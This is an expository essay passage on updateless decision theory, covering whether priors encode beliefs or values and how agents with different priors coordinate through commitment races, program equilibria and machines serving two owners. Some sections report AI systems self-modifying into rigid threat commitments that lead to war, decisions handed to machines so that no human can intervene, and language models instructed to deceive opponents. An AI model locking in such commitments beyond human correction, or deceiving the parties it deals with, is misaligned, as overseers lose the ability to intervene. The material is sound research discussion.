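One could look for a better prize than money. Matolcsi points out that ten dollars during hyperinflation may be worth less than one dollar without it, so bets in dollars give the wrong probability of hyperinflation. He suggests making the prize a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. This works for hyperinflation but not for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because one would have to know whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. It wouldn't settle Emil's case either, because if he cares less about everything in the tails branch, he also cares less about planets there.

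Several other things that an agent does might seem to reveal its beliefs more directly.

Bets within a branch don't show whether Emil's prior reflects his beliefs or his values. Once the coin has landed heads, a factor that applies to the whole heads branch multiplies the value of every option equally, so both versions of Emil accept the same bets.

Learning doesn't help tell the two apart either, because weights of caring respond to evidence exactly as probabilities do. In the earlier example, Emil gave odds of 1 to 15 that the coin was fair, and five tails in ten tosses raised them to about 22,500 to 1. Suppose instead that he starts at even odds and cares 15 times as much about worlds with a weighted coin. The tosses multiply his odds by the same factor as before, his caring divides them by 15, and the result is again about 22,500 to 1.

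Reports are more promising, but how they are obtained matters. Forecasters often receive a score that they can maximise on average only by stating their true probability. If the score pays in dollars, the Emil who cares less about tails will state 0.05 even though he believes 0.5, because money is worth little to him if the coin lands tails. An honest answer given without payment would reveal his actual belief. Demski doubts even this, and treats what people say about their preferences as more behavior that fits both descriptions. That seems too strong for a machine with separate components for making forecasts and assigning values, since an engineer could read each one. Many agents may have no such division, and the question of which description is correct may have no answer for them.

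Schervish and colleagues prove that choices between hypothetical acts would reveal a unique state-dependent utility if an auxiliary experiment determined both the prize and the state of the world. For Emil, this would be a choice between "the coin lands tails and you get 1,000 dollars" and "the coin lands heads and you get 900". If Emil distrusts the coin, he takes the 1,000, because the offer itself determines how the coin lands and his doubts no longer matter. If he instead cares less about what happens in tails, he takes the 900, which he values at 1,710, compared with 100 for the other offer. For offers that involve chance, he also has to accept the experiment's stated probabilities. Belief and value can therefore be distinguished in principle, but only through choices that determine how the coin lands. In counterfactual mugging the coin has already landed, and nobody offers Emil such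 a choice.

### Whether rational agents must share a prior

If priors are beliefs, one can ask whether two rational agents may have different ones. Many economists assume they may not. Under the *common prior assumption*, people's opinions differ only because they have different information. John Harsanyi, who built much of the theory of games with incomplete information, argued that people who have received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, and Aumann cited his argument in 1976.

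Morris (1995) asked why economists found it so natural to assume common priors. Savage's theory derives both probabilities and utilities from a single person's choices, yet economists accepted that utilities are personal and in practice refused to accept that probabilities are. According to Hédoin's *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016), Morris found that most defences of the assumption are pragmatic. One is that without it an economist could explain anything by choosing suitable priors. Hédoin answers that an economist can also explain anything by choosing suitable tastes, and nobody concludes that everyone has the same tastes. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* credits Morris with showing that models with different priors do rule things out.

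The common prior assumption also leads to predictions that look false. If two traders share a prior, each should treat the other's willingness to trade as evidence about what the asset is worth, and in the standard models they end up not trading at all. But in real markets, many people trade because they disagree.

Faruk Gul and Aumann argued about the foundations in 1998. Gul, in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, asked what a prior is supposed to be. It might describe what people believed at some actual earlier time, but then nothing guarantees that they believed the same things. Or there was no such time, and the prior is a device that theorists use to write down what people believe now, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. In that case it is unclear what it would mean for the device to be "common". Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. He proved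 that if people with the same information always have the same probabilities, and they update by Bayes' rule, they have a common prior. Hédoin calls this circular, because the first condition already is the common prior assumption in other words. (Bonanno and Nehring took a different way round Gul's objection. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (1996) characterises versions of the assumption by people's present beliefs alone.)

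None of these economists had updateless agents in mind, and the dispute changes when it is applied to them. Hédoin quotes Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel, who wrote that "it is the conditionals, and not the priors, that are of decision-theoretic significance". This is true of agents that update, but an updateless agent uses its prior every time it acts. Its prior is therefore more than a notational device, and Gul's second reading doesn't apply. His first reading does, and it leaves open whether two such agents start with the same prior.

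Hédoin's further argument against a uniquely rational prior concerns beliefs about other people. Suppose Ann has excellent criteria for choosing a prior about what Bob will do. What Bob does depends on his own prior, so her criteria will help her only if he uses them too, and she has to judge subjectively whether he does. A predictor's forecasts and a partner's policy also depend on another agent's prior, so updateless agents might have different priors about each other even if there were a convincing theory of rational priors for coins.

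Aumann once had a more ambitious argument for a common prior, which he dropped before publication (Gilboa 1992, *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired*). People differ at birth because they have different genes, so imagine them as "empty shells" that can reason but haven't yet learned which genes they will get. Nothing distinguishes one shell from another, so they must have the same prior. Aumann himself found the flaw, which is that identical shells can still disagree. If each contains the sentence "I am more likely than the other to become player 1", they disagree about who will become player 1. Gilboa adds that if the shells have no preferences yet, one can't derive a prior from their choices as Savage did. The argument needs the shells' prior to be pure belief, but the standard way of identifying beliefs doesn't work for them.

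### Hanson's argument from the origin of priors

The economist Robin Hanson has a better argument of this type, which is about what agents that already have priors believe about where those priors came from. If you learned that someone had put a probe in your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random, you would probably want to change it back. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) turned this thought into a condition on rational priors.

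He gives each agent a *pre-prior* q, which covers both the state of the world and which agent gets which prior. An agent i is *pre-rational* if conditioning its pre-prior on the actual assignment of priors gives back its own prior:

q_i(E | p₁, …, p_N) = p_i(E) for every event E.

The right-hand side contains only the agent's own prior. So according to its pre-prior, once the agent knows its own prior, learning anyone else's gives it no further information about the world. The agent must also believe that its prior would have been different only if the events in question had different chances. Hanson later summarised this in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* as the belief that "my prior had special origins".

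If Emil thinks that tails would have been just as likely had he and Rosa received each other's priors, the left-hand side is the same in both cases, but the right-hand side is 0.05 in one and 0.5 in the other. He must give up his prior, give up the symmetry, or fail to be pre-rational. To keep both his prior and his pre-rationality, he would have to believe that his suspicion of the coin arose in a way that tracked the truth about it and that Rosa's trust did not.

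Hanson thinks such beliefs are hard for people to defend. If optimism is partly genetic, the rules of inheritance are the same for you and your sister, and nobody acquires a gene for optimism because optimism is warranted. Cultural transmission doesn't justify such beliefs much better. He concludes that most human disagreement can't come from rational differences in priors.

Wei Dai tested Hanson's pre-rationality condition on an AI whose programmer tosses a coin to decide whether the AI will assign heads a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 on a later toss. The AI knows this and knows that the two tosses are independent. It can't be pre-rational, because that would require the tosses to be connected. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the AI's position, but the AI breaks no law of probability, and Hanson's condition doesn't specify what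 it should believe instead. It is also unclear why an agent that has only a prior should follow a condition on pre-priors. Hanson replied in the comments that it is too much to ask for a method of becoming rational from any starting point, but that one can still collect conditions a rational agent should meet.

The argument also depends on the prior being a belief. If two people discover that they differ only because of genetic chance, Demski finds it reasonable for them to average their beliefs, or do something similar, but not to average their values. He reports that Wei Dai thinks Hanson's reasoning would carry over to utility functions if it worked at all, while Hanson thinks it would not. Hanson knows that one can shift weight between probability and utility without changing any choice, but he responds that we usually mean different things when we call an event unlikely and when we call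 it unimportant. That response is fair for people who can tell which they mean. But an agent that sincerely treats its prior as a measure of how much it cares about different possibilities can accept everything Hanson says about origins and still keep its prior.

### AI systems whose origins are on record

The LessWrong wiki's entry *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* imagines an AI whose drunk programmer set an "optimism" parameter between −100 and +100. Real developers keep better records of their choices, and an AI system could know much more about the source of its prior than any person knows about the source of their own.

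The implications of Hanson's premises depend on how training produced the prior. If two systems differ only in the random numbers used to start their training, neither can think its own origin special, so a difference in their priors is indefensible. If a developer chose a cautious prior because cautious systems had made better forecasts, the system has some reason to think its prior is accurate. If the developer chose it because mistakes in some situations would be very harmful, the prior encodes a value, and Hanson's argument doesn't apply to it.

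Different training data are harder to classify. Hanson would treat them as different information, which the systems could share. But an updateless system's data can be part of its prior, as with the AI that started out with the digits of pi, and then sharing the data doesn't remove the difference.

Suppose Emil is a machine and reads in a log that a random number set his prior probability of tails to 0.05. His prior treats that random number as independent of the coin, so conditioning on the log leaves tails at 0.05. Evidence about a prior's origin affects an agent, whether or not it updates, only if the prior already treats that origin as relevant. If pre-rationality constrains Emil, it constrains which prior he should have started with.

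In that role it matters more for an updateless agent than for an updater, because later evidence may correct an updater's bad prior. But Emil has no motive to comply. If he and Rosa both moved to the average of their priors, 0.275, paying would have an expected value of 202.50 dollars under the new prior, and both would pay. But switching to paying has an expected loss of 45 dollars under Emil's current prior. Hanson's condition also doesn't require the average. Any shared prior would satisfy it, and both would refuse to pay if that prior were below 1/11. Whoever designs the agent is therefore responsible for its prior, unless the design lets the agent revise it on reflection.

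If Emil's prior is a belief, Rosa can argue with him. She can ask where the 0.05 came from and how accurate similar suspicions have been, and he may have to admit that it was a poor choice. If it is a value, she has nothing to correct and can only offer him a deal. With an updateless agent, she may need the deal even after winning the argument, because Emil can concede that his prior was badly chosen and still follow the policy that is best by that prior.

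Emil would accept the same deals whether his prior represents beliefs or values, since his choices depend only on the products of probability and utility. A third party deciding whether to approve a deal would still want to know which it represents. If Rosa and Emil care about different branches, a deal that gives each of them more in the branch they care about more is an ordinary gain from trade. If they hold contradictory beliefs about the coin, their agreement may be spurious unanimity, in which both sign only because each expects the deal to have an effect that the other thinks it won't have.

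## Coordination between agents whose priors differ

So far Rosa and Emil have each faced the predictor alone. When their results depend on what both of them do, a difference in priors can lead to an outcome that both consider the worst available, even if they want exactly the same thing.

### A joint counterfactual mugging

Suppose Rosa and Emil care only about how much money the two of them have in total. The predictor tosses one coin. On heads it asks each of them for 100 dollars. On tails it pays each of them 1,000 dollars, but only if it forecasts that both would have paid on heads. They can't talk to each other. Rosa still gives tails a prior probability of 0.5, and Emil gives it 0.05. (This two-player version of Nesov's game doesn't come from the literature. Its figures follow from the rules by arithmetic.)

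| Who pays on heads | Total on heads | Total on tails | Value by Rosa's prior | Value by Emil's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −200 | 2,000 | 900 | −90 |
| Only one | −100 | 0 | −50 | −95 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rosa's favourite plan is for both to pay, and Emil's is for neither to pay. They agree that the worst plan is for only one of them to pay, because that costs money on heads and wins nothing on tails.

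If each assumes that the other has the same prior, they carry out the worst plan. Rosa pays because she expects Emil to pay, while Emil refuses because he expects Rosa to refuse. If Rosa instead knows Emil's prior, and knows that he takes hers to be the same, she predicts his refusal and keeps her money too. The pair still lose a plan that Rosa values at 900 dollars because their priors differ, but her knowledge of the difference saves them another 50 dollars by her prior, or 95 by his. Two updaters with these priors would never run the risk of one paying alone, because both would see heads and refuse.

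Emil's refusal depends on what he expects of Rosa. If he were certain that she would pay, paying as well would give the pair a 1 in 20 chance of 2,000 dollars, worth 100, at an expected cost of 95, so he would join her. He pays if he is more than 95% sure that she will, while she pays if she is more than 5% sure that he will. So if Emil knows Rosa's prior, and knows that she believes he shares it, he pays and she gets her favourite plan. If each knows the other's prior and knows that the other knows, both plans are stable. Neither wants to depart from whichever plan they both expect, and their priors don't determine which plan that will be.

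Rosa would therefore gain by committing to pay no matter what Emil does, and Emil would gain by committing to refuse no matter what Rosa does, as long as the other finds out. Each has a reason to commit first, even though they have the same goal.

A conditional commitment would at least protect Rosa from paying alone. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes games in which agents propose a joint plan, and a device enforces it only if every agent commits. Otherwise, each agent chooses freely. But Emil would decline Rosa's offer to pay on these terms, since he values the joint plan at −90 dollars and the alternative at zero.

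### Chicken against a predictor that may be crazy

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if both dare to drive on, they crash. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) analyses a version in which an updateless agent plays against a predictor that moves first. The agent sees whether the predictor has dared or swerved, then chooses.

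An ordinary predictor forecasts how the agent will respond and picks its own best move, daring if the agent would swerve and swerving if the agent would dare. But some predictors are "crazy" and dare regardless. The agent gets 0 if it dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if it swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. Let p be the agent's prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

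An agent that always dares gets 0 against an ordinary predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so its policy is worth −10p. Both kinds of predictor will dare an agent that yields, so yielding is worth −1. Always daring is better if p is below 1/10.

Suppose Rosa's p is 0.05 and Emil's is 0.2.

| Policy | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a crazy one | Value by Rosa's prior | Value by Emil's prior |
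|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Yield to a dare | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Emil and Rosa each meet a predictor and see it dare. Emil yields and loses 1, while Rosa drives on and loses 10. Rosa knows that she is about to crash, because only a crazy predictor would dare against someone with her policy. Emil has learned nothing about his predictor, since both kinds dare against him. He still thinks there is an 80% chance that it would have swerved if he had been a driver who never yields. An updater would yield in either position because the predictor has already moved, so every predictor would dare against it.

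As with earlier tosses of the coin, a record of how other predictors had played could bring Rosa and Emil into agreement if their own predictor took that record as given. The dare itself comes too late to help. (Macé and colleagues are mainly interested in an agent that first thinks of crazy predictors when it sees the dare, and in whether it should then rewrite its prior.)

Rosa is herself a "crazy" driver, since the term describes behavior and she dares against every opponent. If two agents with her prior drive at each other, each dares, expecting the other to predict this and yield, and they crash. With these payoffs, she would do better to yield once drivers like her make up more than a tenth of the opponents she might meet. But learning this won't change what she does unless her original policy provided for it.

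### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) named the contest that these games set up. He considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat. So in Chicken, the first player to throw out the steering wheel wins.

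Which agent commits "first" here depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that commits before thinking about its opponent can't be swayed by what the opponent has done, while an opponent that keeps thinking may discover the commitment and adapt to it. Kokotajlo argues that this gives agents a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible, since doing so is like making many commitments at once. They also have an incentive to wait and learn more, but he expects the race to commit first to make them commit much sooner than they otherwise should.

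Two agents risk conflict if each commits without knowing about the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and, although both meant to be fair, each finds the other's demands outrageous and they go to war.

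DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems that can each build a successor that will insist on 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has built, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same. This can happen without any dispute about fairness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to machines.

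Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent could make such a stupid commitment, because the race pressures agents to commit while they are still ignorant, and becoming intelligent later doesn't help. He once resolved to be updateless from the day he heard of the idea, and was later glad that he'd had no way to bind himself. He also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. But a machine, unlike a person, can bind itself by altering its own code, and it may have less reason to worry about its reputation. He is not certain that the problem is big.

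*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent can avoid being influenced by the other party by not simulating it until the agent has made its own commitment. Four days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. A more modest claim survived, that if both sides race and their commitments conflict only a little, the scheme can keep the conflict from growing into a disaster.

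### Deciding what to ignore

An agent that lets its action depend on what it learns about others can respond well to more situations, but it also gives others a way to steer it, as the ordinary predictor steers anyone who yields to dares. A critic of updatelessness argued on LessWrong in 2024 that any rule for when to accept this dependence must rely on the agent's beliefs. In Chicken, the answer depends on p, and in richer games it depends on many such numbers. Agents with different priors will therefore settle on different policies, which may clash.

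If an agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use, others can steer that decision whenever it depends on what the agent has learned. Otherwise, the agent is following a policy that it could have fixed at the start, and that policy had to be chosen using its prior.

A defender of updatelessness replied that a rational agent should never be afraid of information. The defender argued that news can harm an updateless agent only if someone else punishes it for knowing, and that the punisher should lose by this too. The critic agreed that such agents can learn whatever they like, but said their priors still determine which news may change what they do. Rosa decided by her prior that a dare wouldn't change what she did, and Emil decided by his that it would change what he did.

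The two also disagreed about how much intelligence will help. The defender expected superintelligent agents to avoid outcomes that leave everyone worse off. The critic compared this to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as one improves. The comparison shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee success. Smarter agents can find better ways both to coordinate and to get a little more than their share, and it is an open question which effect grows faster. The critic acknowledged that agents will coordinate on a plan if all of them start out confident enough that the others will do their part.

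Another participant suggested a less rigid response to bullies: offer a fair deal and resist just often enough that refusing it is worse for them than accepting. If both sides have the Chicken payoffs given above, tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each side −0.5 on average. An agent could offer the coin toss and, if the opponent dares instead, drive on just over one time in twenty. The opponent then expects slightly less than −0.5 from daring, so an ordinary predictor accepts the toss. Against a crazy predictor, the agent expects about −1.45.

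The whole policy is worth about −0.69 by Emil's prior, which is better than yielding. It is worth about −0.55 by Rosa's, so she still prefers always to dare, at −0.5. The new policy beats both of the others for any prior with p between roughly 0.06 and 0.53. But if Rosa and Emil drove at each other with the policies they prefer, they would crash about one time in twenty.

The same participant proposed that updateless agents score joint policies by an agreed rule. If they agree on how to resolve conflicts of interest, they will all pick the same joint policy and carry out their parts. The critic answered that agents may also disagree about the rule. An agent can insist on its own idea of fairness in the hope that others will adapt, or punish agents whose ideas of fairness differ too much from its own. Again, whether either strategy looks worthwhile depends on the agent's prior about the others.

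The joint mugging shows another gap in the proposal. Rosa and Emil already agree on a rule, to maximise their total money, and they have no conflict of interest. They still rank the joint policies differently because the rule doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. Averaging their priors would favour joint payment, but Emil has no more reason to accept the average than he did when he faced the predictor alone.

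### Several equilibria

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they agree about coins and predictors. A set of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Many games have several equilibria, and an agent that plays its part in one can do very badly against an agent that plays its part in another. The *equilibrium selection problem* is the question of how agents come to play the same one.

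Suppose two AI systems play a lopsided version of Chicken over and over. When the first yields, it loses 1.5 and the second gains 2. When the second yields, it loses 1 and the first gains 5. A crash is worse for both than yielding. They could take turns yielding, which gives the first an average of 1.75 per round and the second 0.5. Or they could aim for equal average payoffs of about 0.9, which requires the first to yield twelve times for every seven times the second does. Either arrangement can be an equilibrium if both systems punish departures from it. But if one system expects turns and the other expects equal payoffs, each will eventually treat a move the other considers fair as a violation and punish it.

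This could easily happen to systems from different developers. Each developer might train a population of agents together until the agents settled on a reasonable convention. Each population would look cooperative when tested by itself, so nobody would see the problem until agents from the two populations met. If developers can talk beforehand, they can agree on a convention, although they may bargain over which one. They would also need to agree on how their agents form beliefs about things that only one side knows, because if a threatener and its target disagree about whether a threat is a bluff, the threat can end up being carried out.

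Equilibrium selection among updateless agents depends partly on their priors, because each agent chooses its policy based on its prior expectations of how strangers will behave. Two updaters who clashed in the first few rounds could each notice what the other was doing and adjust. Updateless agents can adjust only if their policies already allow for it, and an agent that expects others to exploit its flexibility may prefer an inflexible policy.

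An outsider faces the same uncertainty when deciding which game other people should play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who must decide whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken. The right decision can depend on which equilibrium they would reach. The paper's approach is to look for pairs of games where the outsider can infer that the players would do better in one than in the other, without predicting an equilibrium in either. This helps whoever sets up the game, but not players already in it.

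### Agents that read each other's code

Rosa paid alone because she didn't know Emil's prior. If both were programs that could read each other's code, she would know it. Game theorists have studied such programs since 2004, when Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then picks an action. In a program equilibrium, no player can do better by submitting a different program.

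The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both players submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, cooperation is stable, because a player who submits anything else meets defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies more flexible programs that look for proofs. One of these, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When DupocBot plays itself, both copies find such a proof and cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though the definition looks circular.

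Duclaux and colleagues also gave programs only partial information about their opponent, as a probability distribution over what the opponent's program might be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, cooperation was more stable when programs had more information, and a simulated evolutionary process reached it more often. But mutual defection is an equilibrium even with full transparency, so the players still need some process that leads them to mutual cooperation.

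Agents no longer need formal proofs to read each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of another agent's policy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can do this. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, since overtaken by much stronger models, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% of the time after the researchers scrambled every name in the code.

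Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to cooperate honestly, some to deceive where it helped, and some just to maximise their score. They used the scores to work out which types would spread through a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. Which one took over depended on the initial mix, even though every agent could read its opponents' earlier code.

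In theory, transparency makes the selection problem larger, because it adds equilibria. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem* for program games, which shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that the equilibria in his proof are very brittle. They instead study programs that simulate their opponents, and so respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike. A folk theorem also holds for these sturdier programs if they share a source of random numbers.

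DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how programs that can read each other perfectly may still fail to coordinate. Two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first person values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, and the second values them the other way round. Both value slot 3 at 1 and not meeting at 0. Each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way if the opposing program never will. Given this belief, each person's best response is to submit a program that never gives way. Both do so, and no meeting is arranged.

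The beliefs behind this needn't be extreme. If the only alternative is to accept the other person's slot, worth 1, then a program that never yields is the better choice whenever the chance that the other side yields is above one in three. Both people can mistakenly believe the chance is that high. Each program is a policy that its owner chose using the probabilities they held before seeing the other program. The programs do read each other's code, but by then it is too late for the owners to choose different ones.

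DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a *renegotiation* step. If the programs' original choices would clash, each program checks whether the other would switch to an outcome that is better for both, such as meeting at slot 3. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, players are always willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 each in the meeting example. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. They also show that the guarantee can't be raised in general, because some beliefs lead players to get no more than that.

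This requires each player to be confident that the other won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, but it doesn't require a common prior. In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni lists this confidence among the assumptions that need more work, along with the assumption that each side can verify how the other's program would have acted against different opponents. He also says the version of the procedure behind the guarantee needs to be redesigned, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

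A renegotiation step could prevent the worst outcome of the joint mugging, in which Rosa pays alone. By both priors, this is worse than both paying or neither paying, so the programs could agree to switch to one of those two plans. But Rosa would want to switch to joint payment and Emil to joint refusal, and both plans meet the guarantee.

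## Joint policies that settle bets between the parties

When Rosa and Emil share a goal, as in the joint mugging, their different priors only hinder them. But if each cares about their own money instead, both can expect to profit from the difference. Rosa still gives tails a prior probability of 0.5, and Emil gives it 0.05. Suppose they agree before the toss that she will pay him 100 dollars on heads and he will pay her 400 on tails. The bet only moves money between them, but it is worth 0.5 × 400 − 0.5 × 100 = 150 dollars to her by her prior and 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75 dollars to him by his.

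### Why a common prior rules out bets

Before either learns anything, two people with a common prior can't both expect to gain by moving money between them. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that private information doesn't give them a reason to bet, even though it makes their posteriors differ.

An arrangement is *ex ante Pareto-optimal* if no other arrangement would be better for one party, by that party's own prior, without being worse for another, by the other's prior. Suppose that traders who don't seek out risk have reached such an arrangement, and each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that all of them are willing to make some further trade, none of them expects to gain from it. If they all dislike risk, they can't agree on any further trade.

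The proof supposes that everyone's willingness to trade is common knowledge. Then, as in Aumann's proof, everyone is willing to trade at every state in some set M, and each cell of each trader's information partition lies either entirely inside M or entirely outside it. Before anyone learned anything, the traders could have planned to make the trade if the true state lay in M and to do nothing otherwise. If someone gained from trading after learning their information, this plan would have been better for that person and no worse for the others, so the original arrangement would not have been Pareto-optimal.

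Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with two people considering an even bet on whether a number is 1 or 2. A signal from 1 to 5 bears on the answer, and its value is 3. The first person, who would bet on 1, knows only that the signal is 3 or 4, which gives her a 2/3 chance of winning. The second, who would bet on 2, knows only that it is 2 or 3, which also gives him a 2/3 chance. If the signal were 5, she would know it and refuse to bet, because 2 would be very likely. So if he knew only that the signal was 4 or 5 and she was willing to bet, he could infer that it was 4. He would then refuse, because a signal of 4 gives her a 3/4 chance of winning. She can therefore work out that he will accept only if the signal is 3, where their chances are equal. He can reason the same way about her, and if both dislike risk even slightly, neither bets.

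The theorem holds even when the traders have different priors, as long as they agree how likely each signal is given the facts that affect their payoffs, as Ada and Hugo agree how often each kind of coin lands heads. Such traders can disagree about those facts and may want to bet on them before any evidence arrives. Once they have made every bet that appeals to both, private information gives them no reason to make more. With a common prior, traders who dislike risk and have no risks to share are already at a Pareto-optimal arrangement without betting.

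### How far to bet

The economist Robert Wilson worked out in 1968 how a group should divide an uncertain sum when its members have different beliefs. Give Rosa a weight w_R and Emil a weight w_E, and let x(s) be what each receives in branch s. If both receive something in every branch, a division is Pareto-optimal when, for some pair of weights,

w_R × p_R(s) × u_R′(x_R(s)) = w_E × p_E(s) × u_E′(x_E(s)) in every branch s,

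where p is a prior probability and u′ is the value of one more dollar. If the two sides differed in some branch, moving a dollar there would raise the weighted total.

Suppose Rosa and Emil each have 100 dollars however the coin lands, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the money. With equal weights, Wilson's condition then implies that they split the 200 dollars in each branch in proportion to the probabilities they gave that branch.

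| Branch | Rosa's prior | Emil's prior | Rosa holds | Emil holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.95 | 69 | 131 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.05 | 182 | 18 |

By her own prior, Rosa values this as much as a guaranteed 112 dollars, and by his, Emil values it as much as a guaranteed 119, so both would pay to have it instead of a guaranteed 100. If they had a common prior, the same calculation would give each of them 100 in both branches. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) use a diagram to show that when two risk-averse people share a fixed total and their beliefs differ, no division that gives each of them the same positive amount in every branch is efficient.

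### A machine with two owners

Wilson's rule divides money after a single event. A machine that acts for two people over a long period has to make many choices, some of which it can't divide evenly between them.

A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 describes the Pareto-optimal policies for people with a common prior. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a version for machines, in which a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of the owners' utilities, so the owners only have to bargain over the weights. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what replaces the theorem when the owners have different priors, know each other's beliefs, and have nothing more to learn from each other.

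Plot each policy the machine could follow as a point, with its expected utility for Alice, by her prior, on one axis, and its expected utility for Bob, by his, on the other. Before it does anything else, the machine can draw a random number and use it to choose between two policies. If it does, the resulting point lies on the line between the points for those policies, so the achievable points form a shape without dents. Any point on the outer edge of such a shape is the furthest one in some direction. A Pareto-optimal policy π therefore maximises

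w₁ × E₁[U₁; π] + w₂ × E₂[U₂; π]

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to one. E₁ is an expectation by Alice's prior and E₂ by Bob's, so the machine uses each owner's own beliefs to judge how well a policy serves that owner.

To see what the machine does when an observation o arrives, write the sum as one term for each possible observation:

Σ ( w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o; π] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o; π] ).

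If what the machine does after one observation does not affect the other terms, it can maximise each term separately. After observing o, it gives Alice a weight of w₁ × P₁(o) and Bob a weight of w₂ × P₂(o), where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities their priors gave to o. If Alice and Bob share a prior, these probabilities are equal, so the ratio of the weights stays fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

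Critch illustrates this with a cake. A robot will give the whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or give each of them half. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot's camera and a 10% chance of looking green, and Bob thinks the reverse.

An even split is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The colour matters only as something to bet on, since it doesn't affect how good the cake is or who deserves it.

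A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it always cuts the cake in half, and outside that range it favours the same person whatever the colour. (At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but Critch shows that no way of breaking the tie helps.) Every such robot is worse than the bet for at least one of them. Under Critch's rule, if the weights start equal, Alice's rises to 0.9 when the cake looks red. This is above 2/3, so she gets the cake. If the two had been only 60% confident in their opposite predictions, her weight would have risen only to 0.6, and the robot would still have cut the cake in half. Halving it would also have been better for both, since the bet would have been worth only 18 to each.

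The machine gives more weight to the wishes of the owner who forecast its camera correctly because both owners asked for this arrangement, each expecting to be the accurate one, and not because accuracy makes an owner more deserving. Critch also shows that the machine behaves like a single updater that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one, Alice's beliefs describe how things work and her utility function is the right one to pursue. In the other, Bob's beliefs and utility function are the right ones. The weights are the machine's posterior probabilities for the two worlds. He suggests that people who feel they are discovering moral truths by observing the world may be doing something similar.

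The ratio P₁(o) / P₂(o) that shifts the weights is the same ratio that settles down when two agents' forecasts merge. For Ada and Hugo, it settles at 9 if the coin favours heads. If they owned a machine and started with equal weights, Ada would end up with 90% of the weight and keep it, long after the two had come to agree about the coin. With two dogmatists who each rule out the other's view, the ratio normally goes to zero or grows without limit, and one of them loses all influence. (Neither Critch nor the literature on merging draws this connection, but it follows from the two results.)

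### An agent that changes sides

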